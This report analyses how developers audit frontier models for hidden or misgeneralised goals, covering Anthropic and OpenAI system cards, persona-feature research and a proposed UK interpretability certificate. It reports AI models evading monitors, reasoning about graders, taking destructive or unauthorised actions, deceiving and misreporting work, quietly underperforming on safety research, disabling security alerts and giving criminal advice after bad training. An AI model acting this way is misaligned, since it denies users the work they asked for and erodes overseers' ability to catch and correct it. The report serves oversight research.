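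The earlier exercises went better, but most were easier. Auditors found the hidden motive in the 2025 rehearsal, the only major exercise in which researchers had worked hard to hide the problem. In another exercise, an automated audit rated four subtly misaligned models below comparable ordinary ones, and a short manual review found serious deception in all four. That review also found some worrying behaviour in the ordinary models, so a strict auditor might have raised false alarms.

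Anthropic chose the problems in the four exercises, so they are not a fair sample of the problems an audit might face. Even if they were, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. A regulator can also learn little about white-box tools from these exercises, because several of the successes came from behavioural audits.

### What the verdict rested on

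Anthropic concluded with moderate confidence that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of six dangerous courses of action, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself outside the company. It first cited its experience with earlier models, which had shown no sign of coherent bad goals over long use. It gave that experience less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger step up in ability. It also cited its checks on training data and environments, the audit, and pilot use by staff.

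None of this rules out a model that hides its goals well. Anthropic's main answer is that Mythos Preview wasn't capable enough to do so. When given a secret task to carry out while reasoning at length, it escaped a monitor's notice only about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. It could not reliably keep a password secret over a long conversation. Researchers also asked it to take an action 1% of the time, as a model might to avoid being caught in testing. It never took the action in 4,000 attempts unless they gave it a source of randomness or a method.

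White-box evidence plays a small part in the final argument. The overall assessment of alignment mentions it only for the steering against evaluation awareness. Elsewhere, Anthropic cites the "limited amount" of white-box work on recent models as further reassurance. Anthropic would probably have reached the same verdict without this evidence, but with more doubt about evaluation awareness. The argument from limited capabilities mattered more, because Anthropic would have had much less reason to rule out a hidden goal without it.

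The argument from limited capabilities will weaken as models improve, and a technical error may already have weakened it. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the error gave the scoring system access to the model's private reasoning. This could have taught the model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning, and Anthropic doesn't know whether it did. The company says it did not train the model against its activation monitors, so these remain a more independent check, as Amodei had recommended. But it did sometimes fix training problems that the monitors had revealed.

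Limited capabilities also don't protect against a misgeneralised goal that the model isn't hiding but that no test has triggered. Anthropic accepts that some of this risk remains. It thinks the risk is low mainly because pilot use probably included situations relevant to all six dangers.

### Later system cards and outside review

Anthropic kept using white-box analysis after Mythos Preview, starting with Claude Opus 4.7, but the problems it had found persisted. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that its internals indicate awareness that these actions are transgressions. The company rates the model's behaviour as slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview and about level with that of Claude Opus 4.8, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from late May.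 Both newer models show significant evaluation awareness and reasoning about graders, which they do not always put into words.

Mythos 5's written reasoning is also denser and harder to follow than that of earlier models. If this continues, auditors will learn less from reading it, and white-box tools will become more important.

The overall ratings have changed less than these findings might suggest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again describes the alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. The later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more cautious in one respect, citing "increased uncertainty" following incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

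Outsiders have examined parts of the Mythos Preview assessment. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the model's internal use and found several new weaknesses. The best human-devised attack got past the monitor nearly every time. Because the monitor reads text, the exercise did not test Anthropic's claims about activations. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights the model's unwritten reasoning about its grader and the 24-hour check, but it relies on Anthropic's account of both. To check that account, a reviewer would need Mythos Preview's activations. Anthropic has released code and trained verbalisers for some open models, so anyone can test the method itself.

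## OpenAI: internal signs of misalignment and the evidence behind release decisions

OpenAI has published some of the best evidence that a model's activations can show signs of misalignment before ordinary tests do. But when it releases a model, the evidence of alignment it reports comes mostly from the model's behaviour and written reasoning. Such evidence was enough for OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, so a developer can hold back a model without using interpretability. However, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, had a fault that pre-release tests had not revealed.

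### From bad car advice to robbing a bank

Anthropic lists emergent misalignment as one of five sources of misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, with correct and incorrect answers, and then trained copies of the model on either the correct or the incorrect ones. When a user asked a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment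 than obviously wrong ones, which makes the problem harder to prevent by skimming the training data.

The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which holds too little information to specify a detailed villain, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the model already had some representation of one and that the training strengthened it.

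Emergent misalignment resembles goal misgeneralisation in that two explanations fit the training equally well. The model could have learned to give bad advice about cars, or to act like the sort of character who would give it, and only questions on other subjects distinguish the two. But in emergent misalignment, the training itself rewarded bad behaviour, whereas all the warehouse robot's deliveries in training were correct. The robot's case would be equivalent if the firm had rewarded it for dropping one supplier's parcels and then found it ramming the forklifts. A careful reviewer could notice the dropped parcels in the training records. A model that acts like a villain also need not be working towards any particular outcome, so methods that detect emergent misalignment may not detect a misgeneralised goal.

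### Finding the persona in the activations

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o with its misaligned copies:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer.
2. They gave 44 prompts that tend to provoke misbehaviour to the model before and after the bad training, and selected 1,000 features whose average activation had risen.
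3. They steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of its answers incoherent.
4. They read the texts on which each of the ten was most active to work out what it represented.

The strongest feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that try to get round a model's rules by giving it a persona. Several others concerned sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

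Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it misbehave, and steering the misaligned copies away from it made them behave better. This is stronger causal evidence than the steering vectors provided for the maze agent, each of which worked in only one direction. But the toxic persona explains only part of the misbehaviour. It made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas the satire feature produced factual errors. No single feature reproduced any misaligned copy's full pattern of misbehaviour.

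### An early warning, or a false alarm

An auditor could have used the rise in the toxic persona feature to identify every misaligned model in this set with no false alarms. A regulator should not expect the same accuracy elsewhere, because the researchers had used many of these misaligned models to choose the feature. They had also trained each model only briefly on a narrow subject, which made the changes easier to find.

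The researchers then tested whether the toxic persona feature could give a warning before a model misbehaved. They mixed good and bad examples in different proportions and found mild misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment.

If the models with 5% bad data would sometimes misbehave outside the test, the feature gave an early warning of a real problem that the test missed. If they never would, it raised a false alarm, although a developer might still be glad to learn that its training data contained errors. The experiment doesn't show which is true.

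A model that had learned to cheat on coding problems provides better evidence. It also scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active in this model, even though the researchers had chosen the feature for a different kind of misalignment.

Wang and colleagues proposed building an early warning system on such features, but acknowledged that they had studied a fairly easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could provoke it at will and could grade it automatically. When they ranked the features using only the training data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had risen most. Somebody reading that list would probably notice a feature for toxic speech. But if a model had learned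 a misgeneralised goal, the corresponding list might contain nothing that looked out of place.

The researchers also found that training a misaligned model on only 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its broad misbehaviour, and that training on good health advice worked nearly as well. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. A developer that retrains a model until it passes a general test of misalignment may therefore leave part of the original fault in place.

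### The correction of December 2025

Selecting the features whose activation rises most has a weakness, because a feature can rise without causing the misbehaviour. Features that do cause it may rise less and never reach the steering stage. The method also needs a well-behaved version of the same model for comparison. Two of the researchers addressed both problems in a follow-up. Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, take one model, collect good and bad answers that it gave to the same prompt, and estimate how much each feature contributed to each answer:

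δᵢ = −(**g** · **d**ᵢ)((**a** − **ā**) · **d**ᵢ)

Here **a** is the activation at one position in the prompt, **ā** is the average activation over many prompts, and **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature i. The gradient **g** measures how a slight change in the activation would change the model's loss on the answer, which is higher for less likely answers. The first bracket, with its minus sign, measures how much more likely the answer becomes as the feature gets stronger. The second measures how far the feature is above its usual level. A feature scores highly only if it could promote the answer and was active at the time. The researchers average the scores over the prompt and subtract the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one.

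The formula is an approximation, but it avoids rerunning the model for each of about two million features. The researchers tested it with 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on bad health advice, and with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed users' beliefs. In both cases, steering showed that more of the formula's top 100 features changed the behaviour than the older method's top 100.

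The researchers called one feature "provocative" because it responded to heated political argument and steering with it made models provocative and extreme. It increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation of users' beliefs by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. An auditor who traces one fault to its cause may therefore learn something about another.

Dupré la Tour and Mossing expect the older method to do even worse after broad training, when many features change at once. Models awaiting release have usually had broad training, so the correction matters for audits. But the new method needs examples of the bad answers, which a developer has only if it has already noticed the fault.

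*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) deals with a different limitation, that researchers had found the persona by studying models that were already misaligned. Here, researchers extracted the persona's directions before training any misaligned model, and checked their interventions against random directions. A developer could in principle set up an alarm of this kind before training starts, but it would detect only bad personas.

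### How OpenAI measures alignment

In a post from late 2026, *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI describes three approaches. It does not mention activations or any other white-box method.

The first is a fixed set of tests for known problems, such as getting round restrictions or misleading users about unfinished work. These allow OpenAI to compare one model with the next, but the models may recognise them as tests. In one study, models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although OpenAI had expected models to behave better when they knew they were being tested. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in use, so the test could rank models. But it did not accurately measure the rate of misbehaviour, which a regulator would need to know to decide whether a model was safe enough.

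The second approach is to observe models during training and in real use. In one example from OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover security notifications and disabled the alerts. OpenAI warns that monitors can miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that its own researchers use models differently from other people. OpenAI can also replay real conversations with a new model and simulate the tools, but flaws in the simulation may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

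In the third, OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. The agents alter a task, see what the model does and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. OpenAI wants these searches to become a core source of evidence for its safety cases, but says the effort is still maturing. The searches cover more situations than a fixed test, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is sound.

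### The evidence for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which bases its case for alignment on these behavioural approaches. OpenAI reports large improvements over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One test gave the models very hard hacking problems and the chance to cheat by attacking a nearby system that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

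The outside evaluators were more cautious. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Apollo Research had three days for its tests. In one test, Astra falsified data in only 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed that it suspected it was being tested in 41 to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

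White-box evidence would have helped most here. Anthropic had suppressed evaluation awareness inside Mythos Preview and repeated its audit. OpenAI instead compared the two models on replayed tasks where neither had mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. That comparison may still include tasks on which a model recognised a test without saying so.

Astra's written reasoning had also become less reliable as evidence. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also describe a sunlit desk while working out the answer to an unrelated question. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that such results underscore the need for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the model's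 reasoning. But the system card's sections on alignment and monitoring mention activation monitoring only as something OpenAI is investigating or might use.

OpenAI also said in the system card that it would not accept further losses in its ability to monitor models "beyond a limit", unless it had new ways to show that alignment generalises. In November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings from that model's system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. None of the quoted findings mentions activations. OpenAI did not say what its limit was, so outsiders cannot tell how close GPT-6.2 Astra came to it.

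### The model that OpenAI withheld

Between these two releases, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model also used external tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up on hard tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

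All the reported evidence is about behaviour. OpenAI may also have looked at the model's activations, but testers can find the faults it described by comparing what a model did with its instructions and with its own account of what it did. The case therefore shows that a release condition can stop a release without interpretability, even when withholding the model is commercially costly. The case is a weaker precedent for regulation, because Jain said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and OpenAI set that bar itself. Nobody outside the company can check whether that bar would have stopped another model with slightly milder faults.

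According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to keep the same base model, look for the root cause of the problem, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. As with any retraining after a failed check, the new model may only have learned to pass the check. Dupré la Tour and Mossing's method is well suited to the search for a root cause, since OpenAI already had examples of the bad behaviour.

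GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, less than two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) gives stronger safeguards as the reason for scrapping the earlier version. Yet Mowshowitz quotes a finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This is close to one of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have reduced the fault to an acceptable level, but not to the level of the model released in September.

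### A fault that appeared only in use

OpenAI was already testing for the kind of faults that GPT-6.1 Astra had, but GPT-6 Astra had a different problem. According to a later OpenAI report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the company's researchers noticed that when they used the model for safety research, it added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

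OpenAI then built a test with matched coding tasks, which it presented either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety versions and 16% on the capability versions. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Most of Astra's gap remained after OpenAI removed the runs in which the model openly refused or wrote that it would withhold help. The gap shrank substantially only when OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt.

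Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, says there is no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically. He thinks it may treat these tasks as dubious without refusing them outright. Safety research often involves work such as writing attacks on models, which resembles the requests that models learn to refuse. If he is right, the underperformance looks like misgeneralisation from safety training. Claude's excessive refusals of safety research were obvious to users, but quiet underperformance is easy to mistake for difficulty with the task.

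Before release, the AI Security Institute had tested for a similar fault. It looked for signs that Astra would sabotage safety research without being asked to, and found none. OpenAI had also admitted in the system card, quoted by Transformer, that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

We can therefore learn little about how many faults OpenAI misses from the ones it caught in GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests are most likely to catch faults that are frequent, visible in the output and anticipated by the testers, so the faults they catch are not a representative sample of all the faults a model has. Calculating a detection rate also requires the number of faults missed, which a record of catches does not include.

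A developer could estimate that number by comparing two methods. Suppose tests find 12 faults in a model and observation of real use finds 10, with 6 on both lists. If the methods work independently, the tests catch about 6 faults in 10, so the model has about 20 faults. The two lists cover 16 of them, so about 4 remain unfound. But if both methods rely on the model's outputs and written reasoning, they will tend to miss the same hard-to-spot faults, and the estimate will be too low. A white-box method could improve the estimate even if it found fewer faults than the tests, provided it did not tend to miss the same ones.

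## A proposed interpretability certificate and what passing it would have to prove

A short project outline, posted anonymously online, proposes a kind of release requirement that existing laws lack. Developers could not offer high-risk models to people in the UK without an "Interpretability Readiness Level" certificate. The outline has no official standing, but it is specific enough to compare with what evaluators can measure. They could already check parts of it, mostly those that need no interpretability. To prove that its audit would find a hidden goal, a developer would need a high success rate on many independent planted goals that resemble those arising in ordinary training. Regulators routinely demand this kind of evidence from makers of medical tests, but those makers can use real infections.

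### The certificate and its five clauses

The outline starts from the fact that people in Britain can use ChatGPT or DeepSeek through overseas services that meet no UK safety standard. Parliament would pass a short act, and ministers would fill in the details later. The certificate would apply to roughly the models that the EU classes as a systemic risk. Developers would have to provide extra evidence for systems that act on their own initiative, modify themselves, start other agents or carry a goal from one task to the next. If the evidence was incomplete, unreliable or easy to game, the developer would get no certificate and have to offer a weaker model or block British users. The authorities could order app stores, payment firms and search engines to stop supporting an uncertified model.

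Taken literally, the refusal rule would fail every frontier model today, because nobody has complete evidence about any model's goals. The outline doesn't say how much incomplete evidence would be enough to pass. The extra requirements also depend on tendencies that a model might hide from its testers, so they might not be applied to the most worrying models.

Under the first clause, a developer would have to show causal control over a model's high-risk components, including whatever makes it act as an agent. Evaluators can already measure part of this by strengthening or weakening a feature and recording how much the behaviour changes, as OpenAI did with the toxic persona. But they cannot measure what share of the risky components a developer controls, because nobody has a full list of them. A developer could report how much of the variance in the activations its tools recover, though a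 dangerous computation might be in the remainder. Some models may also have no such component, as the maze agent's habit of going up and right suggests.

The second clause covers deception and lists three checks without defining them: "oversight transformations", detection of sandbagging, and "irrelevant-task canaries". An oversight transformation is presumably a change in how closely the model seems to be watched, and a canary is presumably a harmless task on which any sudden change in behaviour would be suspicious. Evaluators could run both of these checks today and count how often the behaviour changes, but they don't know how often such a change reveals a bad goal. They do have a measurement for sandbagging, since the human auditors scored poorly in the sandbagging game. The research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) still includes two relevant open questions, whether several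 lie detectors work better than one probe and whether training a model to keep a secret makes white-box methods more effective.

The third clause, on behaviour under changed conditions, is the easiest to measure. Testers change the conditions and record how often the model fails, without looking inside it. This clause is also the closest to goal misgeneralisation, because moving the coin in CoinRun was a test of this kind. Its weakness is that the testers choose the changes. The warehouse firm could dim the lights, rearrange the shelves and add forklifts, and its robot might pass every test because nobody had thought to pack glassware in a brown box.

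To prevent gaming, the fourth clause provides for secret tests that change regularly, several independent red teams, and small alterations to the test inputs. A regulator could immediately measure the gap between an audit's success on published test models and on secret ones. A large gap would suggest that the developer had tuned its audit to the published models. But a secret set becomes less useful each time a developer learns which models it got wrong, so evaluators would have to keep planting new goals in test models.

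The fifth clause gives evaluators read-only access to the model's parameters in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that stops them from copying the model. This conflicts with the first clause, because evaluators have to run the model to record its activations, alter those activations to test causes, and train a copy of the model to plant a goal. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a detailed plan for independent audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect higher levels of assurance to require deeper access, such as permission to modify the model. They also report that Anthropic and AISI have taken part in tests of secure enclaves for this purpose, but so far only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

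### How many planted goals an audit has to find

Suppose that evaluators plant goals in *n* copies of a model and the audit finds all of them. If the audit's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this perfect score is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, we rule out any miss rate that would have made the score less than 5% likely. The highest miss rate that survives is

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This 95% upper bound is about 19% for 14 goals and 5% for 56. Getting it below 1% takes at least 299 goals, or 473 if the audit misses one. The same formula applies to false alarms. An audit would have to clear 59 sound models without a mistake to show that its false alarm rate is below 5%, and the sandbagging game had only three. Audits are far from such scores, since the best tool on AuditBench succeeded in 58% of runs.

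The formula also treats each goal as an independent trial, but AuditBench's 56 models cover 14 behaviours, with four versions of each. An auditor who knows how to spot flattery in one model has a better chance of spotting it in the other three. A common rough correction divides the number of models by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of versions of each behaviour and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 1, the 56 models count as 14 and the bound is 19% again. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 22 and the bound is roughly 12.5%. The true correlation on AuditBench is probably well below 1, because success depended heavily on how researchers had planted a behaviour and trained the model to hide it.

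Medical researchers have the same problem when one patient supplies several samples. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) assumes that makers of medical tests use only one sample from each patient, and tells those who can't to consult the agency's statisticians.

Evaluators can correct for planted goals being related to each other, but no formula corrects for planting the wrong kinds of goal. The bound applies only to the kinds of goal that the planted ones fairly represent. Suppose half the bad goals that arise in ordinary training are unlike any the evaluators planted, and the audit misses all of those. The audit could then detect all 299 planted goals and still miss just over half of all real cases. The FDA warns that adding subjects to a study does not reduce bias, although choosing the right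 subjects may.

### What a clean result is worth

A regulator ultimately wants to know how likely it is that a model that passed the audit has a bad goal anyway. This depends on the detection rate *d*, the false alarm rate *f*, and the chance *p* that the model had a bad goal before anyone looked:

P(bad goal | clean result) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

If *p* and *f* are both 5%, for example, 100 out of 2,000 models have a bad goal. An audit that detects 90% of these misses 10 and clears 1,805 of the 1,900 sound models. So 10 of the 1,815 models it clears are bad, or about 0.6%. The audit also flags 90 bad models and 95 sound ones, so slightly over half of its alarms are false.

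| Detection rate | Chance of a bad goal after a clean result | Chance of a bad goal after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 34% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 49% |

With a detection rate of 10%, a clean result hardly changes the regulator's opinion of a model, because the audit flags bad models only slightly more often than sound ones. Even with a detection rate of 90%, a regulator that refused a certificate after every alarm would reject about as many sound models as bad ones. An alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate a model further, but is weak grounds by itself for a ban.

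Nobody knows the right value for *p*. If half of all models of some type had bad goals, a model that passed the 90% audit would still have about a 9.5% chance of having one. A regulator can avoid having to choose *p* by setting an upper limit on (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), the factor by which a clean result multiplies the odds of a bad goal. In the table, this factor is 0.95 in the first row, 0.53 in the second and 0.11 in the third.

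On these figures, making test goals more representative can also help more than adding extra ones. If an audit finds all 14 planted goals and those goals fairly represent the real ones, a clean result reduces the chance of a bad goal from 5% to about 1.1%, even if the miss rate is as high as the 19% bound. If an audit finds all 299 planted goals but misses every real goal in the unfamiliar half, a clean result may leave a 2.7% chance, even though the evaluators planted more than twenty times as many goals.

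### How regulators approve an HIV test

The EU already has a rule of the kind that such a certificate would need. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) sets minimum performance for tests that detect HIV and several other infections. A standard HIV antibody test must be tried on at least 400 positive samples of HIV-1, the most common type of the virus, and at least 100 of HIV-2, and must correctly identify all of them. By the formula above, a perfect score on 400 samples limits the miss rate to about 0.7%, and one on 100 samples to about 3%.

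The regulation also requires the samples to include at least three of every available subtype of HIV-1. Three samples are too few to estimate a miss rate, since a test that detected all three could still have a miss rate of 63%, but they are enough to reveal a test that cannot detect that subtype at all. At least 40 samples must come from very early infections, which are the hardest for antibody tests to detect. For these, the test only has to match the state of the art. The maker must also try the test on at least 5,000 blood donors, and it may wrongly flag at most 0.5% of them. Finally, the maker must try it on at least 100 samples that are likely to cause wrong results, such as those from pregnant women and recently vaccinated people.

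A regulator could write a similar rule for alignment audits. It would list several families of planted goals, with a few examples of each. The hard cases would include goals that evaluators had mixed into broad training and models they had trained not to reveal their goals. On these, an audit might only have to match the best available audit. The sound models would include many with harmless oddities, like those that misled the auditors in the sandbagging game.

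The EU regulation also leaves makers free to decide much of how a test works. The European Commission lets them depart from the specifications if they show that their own solution is at least as safe and performs at least as well. The same freedom would address Anthropic's worry that detailed standards go out of date within months, because a developer could replace its sparse autoencoder with a better tool as long as the detection rate didn't fall.

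Two differences make the comparison less encouraging. The first is that laboratories can confirm in other ways that HIV samples come from people who have the virus, but developers usually have no equivalent way to confirm a goal that arose by accident. The FDA calls the best available way of establishing whether a patient has a condition the "reference standard". Without one, it advises makers to report only how often their test agrees with another test, since both could be wrong. For planted goals, the record of what researchers trained can serve as the reference standard, provided they check that the training worked. Accidental goals usually have no such record, so if a probe and a verbaliser both find no misgeneralised goal in an ordinary model, the developer has shown only that the two methods agree.

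The other difference is that laboratories use the same HIV test on millions of people, while developers have to fit many white-box tools to each new model. A sparse autoencoder that worked on one model is a different instrument from the one trained for the next. The FDA recommends that makers study the final version of a device, used according to its final instructions. For an audit, this would mean planting goals in copies of the model that the developer wants to release, so read-only access would not be enough.

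The FDA recommends reporting test results as fractions and percentages with 95% confidence intervals, and warns against discarding unclear results. Following this advice would improve most published audits. In the FDA's worked example, a test detects a condition in 44 of the 51 patients who have it, or 86.3%, with an interval from 74.3% to 93.2%. A certificate could report how many planted goals were detected in the same form, along with the number of false alarms and how many times the developer retrained the model before it passed.

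### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators face a problem closer to that of the warehouse robot, because they have to judge learned behaviour. A paper by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, describes the main challenge as guaranteeing that training on sampled data "can generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data" (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021). EASA proposed "learning assurance", in which the maker provides evidence about the data and the learning process as well as the finished system.

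This evidence applies to a declared operational domain. In a paper for an aviation conference, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask what task a system supports, what its limits are and what it should not be used for. The maker then shows that the system works within those limits, including in abnormal conditions and edge cases, and the operator watches for changes once it is in service. A system that recognises runways from a cockpit camera can have a fairly clear domain, but a general-purpose language model cannot, because its users keep inventing new tasks for it. A developer could still ask for a certificate that covers only one use, such as writing code without internet access. Testing would be more manageable, but the developer would have to give up much of what makes the model valuable.

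EASA's approach to software tools may be easier to adopt. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool may need no approval of its own. If they rely on the output for safety without checking it, the tool should meet a standard that reflects the risk. When Anthropic's researchers used a verbaliser to trace the cause of Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies, they confirmed the explanation it suggested by finding the faulty training examples. An error by the verbaliser would only have wasted their time. But a developer that cites a verbaliser's failure to detect a hidden goal as evidence that the model has none is relying on a result nobody can check. A regulator following EASA's principle would require a measured detection rate for the second use and could exempt the first.

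Aviation also suggests how long such rules can take. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. They were still a proposal in September 2026, five years after the agency described the problem, and most of the systems they cover do much less than a frontier language model.

### Disclosure and graded audits

Disclosure is probably the least burdensome alternative to a pass-or-fail certificate. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* suggests that requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability before release could help. It adds that disclosure would probably not be enough to rank their efforts, and that standard metrics may be premature. The memo also recommends that federal agencies prefer interpretable AI when they buy systems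 for high-stakes work. A developer that did badly would then lose a contract rather than a whole market, so mistakes in the ranking would do less damage. But agencies would still need a ranking, and companies would optimise for whatever it measured.

Brundage and colleagues propose audits at four AI Assurance Levels, which tell outsiders how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 is an audit of a single system, typically over a few weeks. The auditors have black-box access and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that it would cost $300,000 to $600,000.
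- AAL-2 lasts months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditors see some of the model's internals, read internal documents and interview staff.
- AAL-3 lasts years. The auditors have full white-box access and do comprehensive interpretability research on the models. Brundage and colleagues thought it might be feasible by early 2027 if companies and governments invested soon.
- AAL-4 adds continuous checks on computing hardware, so that even a company determined to cheat would struggle to do so. They considered it infeasible when they wrote in January 2026.

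The paper estimates that the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

This scheme is more practical than the certificate because a regulator could start with what auditors can do now and ask for more later. But the levels mainly measure how far auditors have to trust the company. An honest company can have a deceptive model, and its auditors could inspect every document and activation without recognising the model's goal. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that alignment techniques could still have unknown weaknesses even at AAL-3. A regulator that wanted assurance about goals would have to require a detection rate as well, whichever level it chose.

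An interpretability certificate would also need qualified auditors. UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, has set up a committee to define good practice in certifying AI management systems. A management system certificate covers how a company organises its work, so an auditor could correctly award one to a company whose model has the wrong goal.

### Public small-scale models and interpretable designs

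Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring each frontier developer to publish a small "analog" of its model, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The developer would train the analog on the same data as the large model, then train it to imitate the large model's outputs (distillation). Anyone could study the analog to develop safety methods for the large model. The researchers estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

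The best evidence from Upadhyay and colleagues, who all work at the company Martian, is that some interventions transfer between models. In one experiment they cite, researchers found a steering vector that suppressed a backdoor in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then translated it for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where it cut the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5%. But the largest of these models is only six times the size of the smallest. A frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog, and Upadhyay and colleagues accept that large models may behave in ways that small ones don't.

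Analogs are less promising for detecting goal misgeneralisation than for research in general. Distillation rewards the small model for giving the same outputs as the large one, but two models can give the same outputs while pursuing different goals. In the experiments with coloured lines and gems, agents that differed only in their random seed preferred different objects. An analog of the warehouse robot might have learned to carry fragile parcels even if the original had not, and an auditor who examined the analog would wrongly clear the original. Developers would also publish the analog one to three months after deploying the large model, too late to inform the decision to release it. Public analogs would still give researchers many realistic models in which to plant goals, which would help them build better audits.

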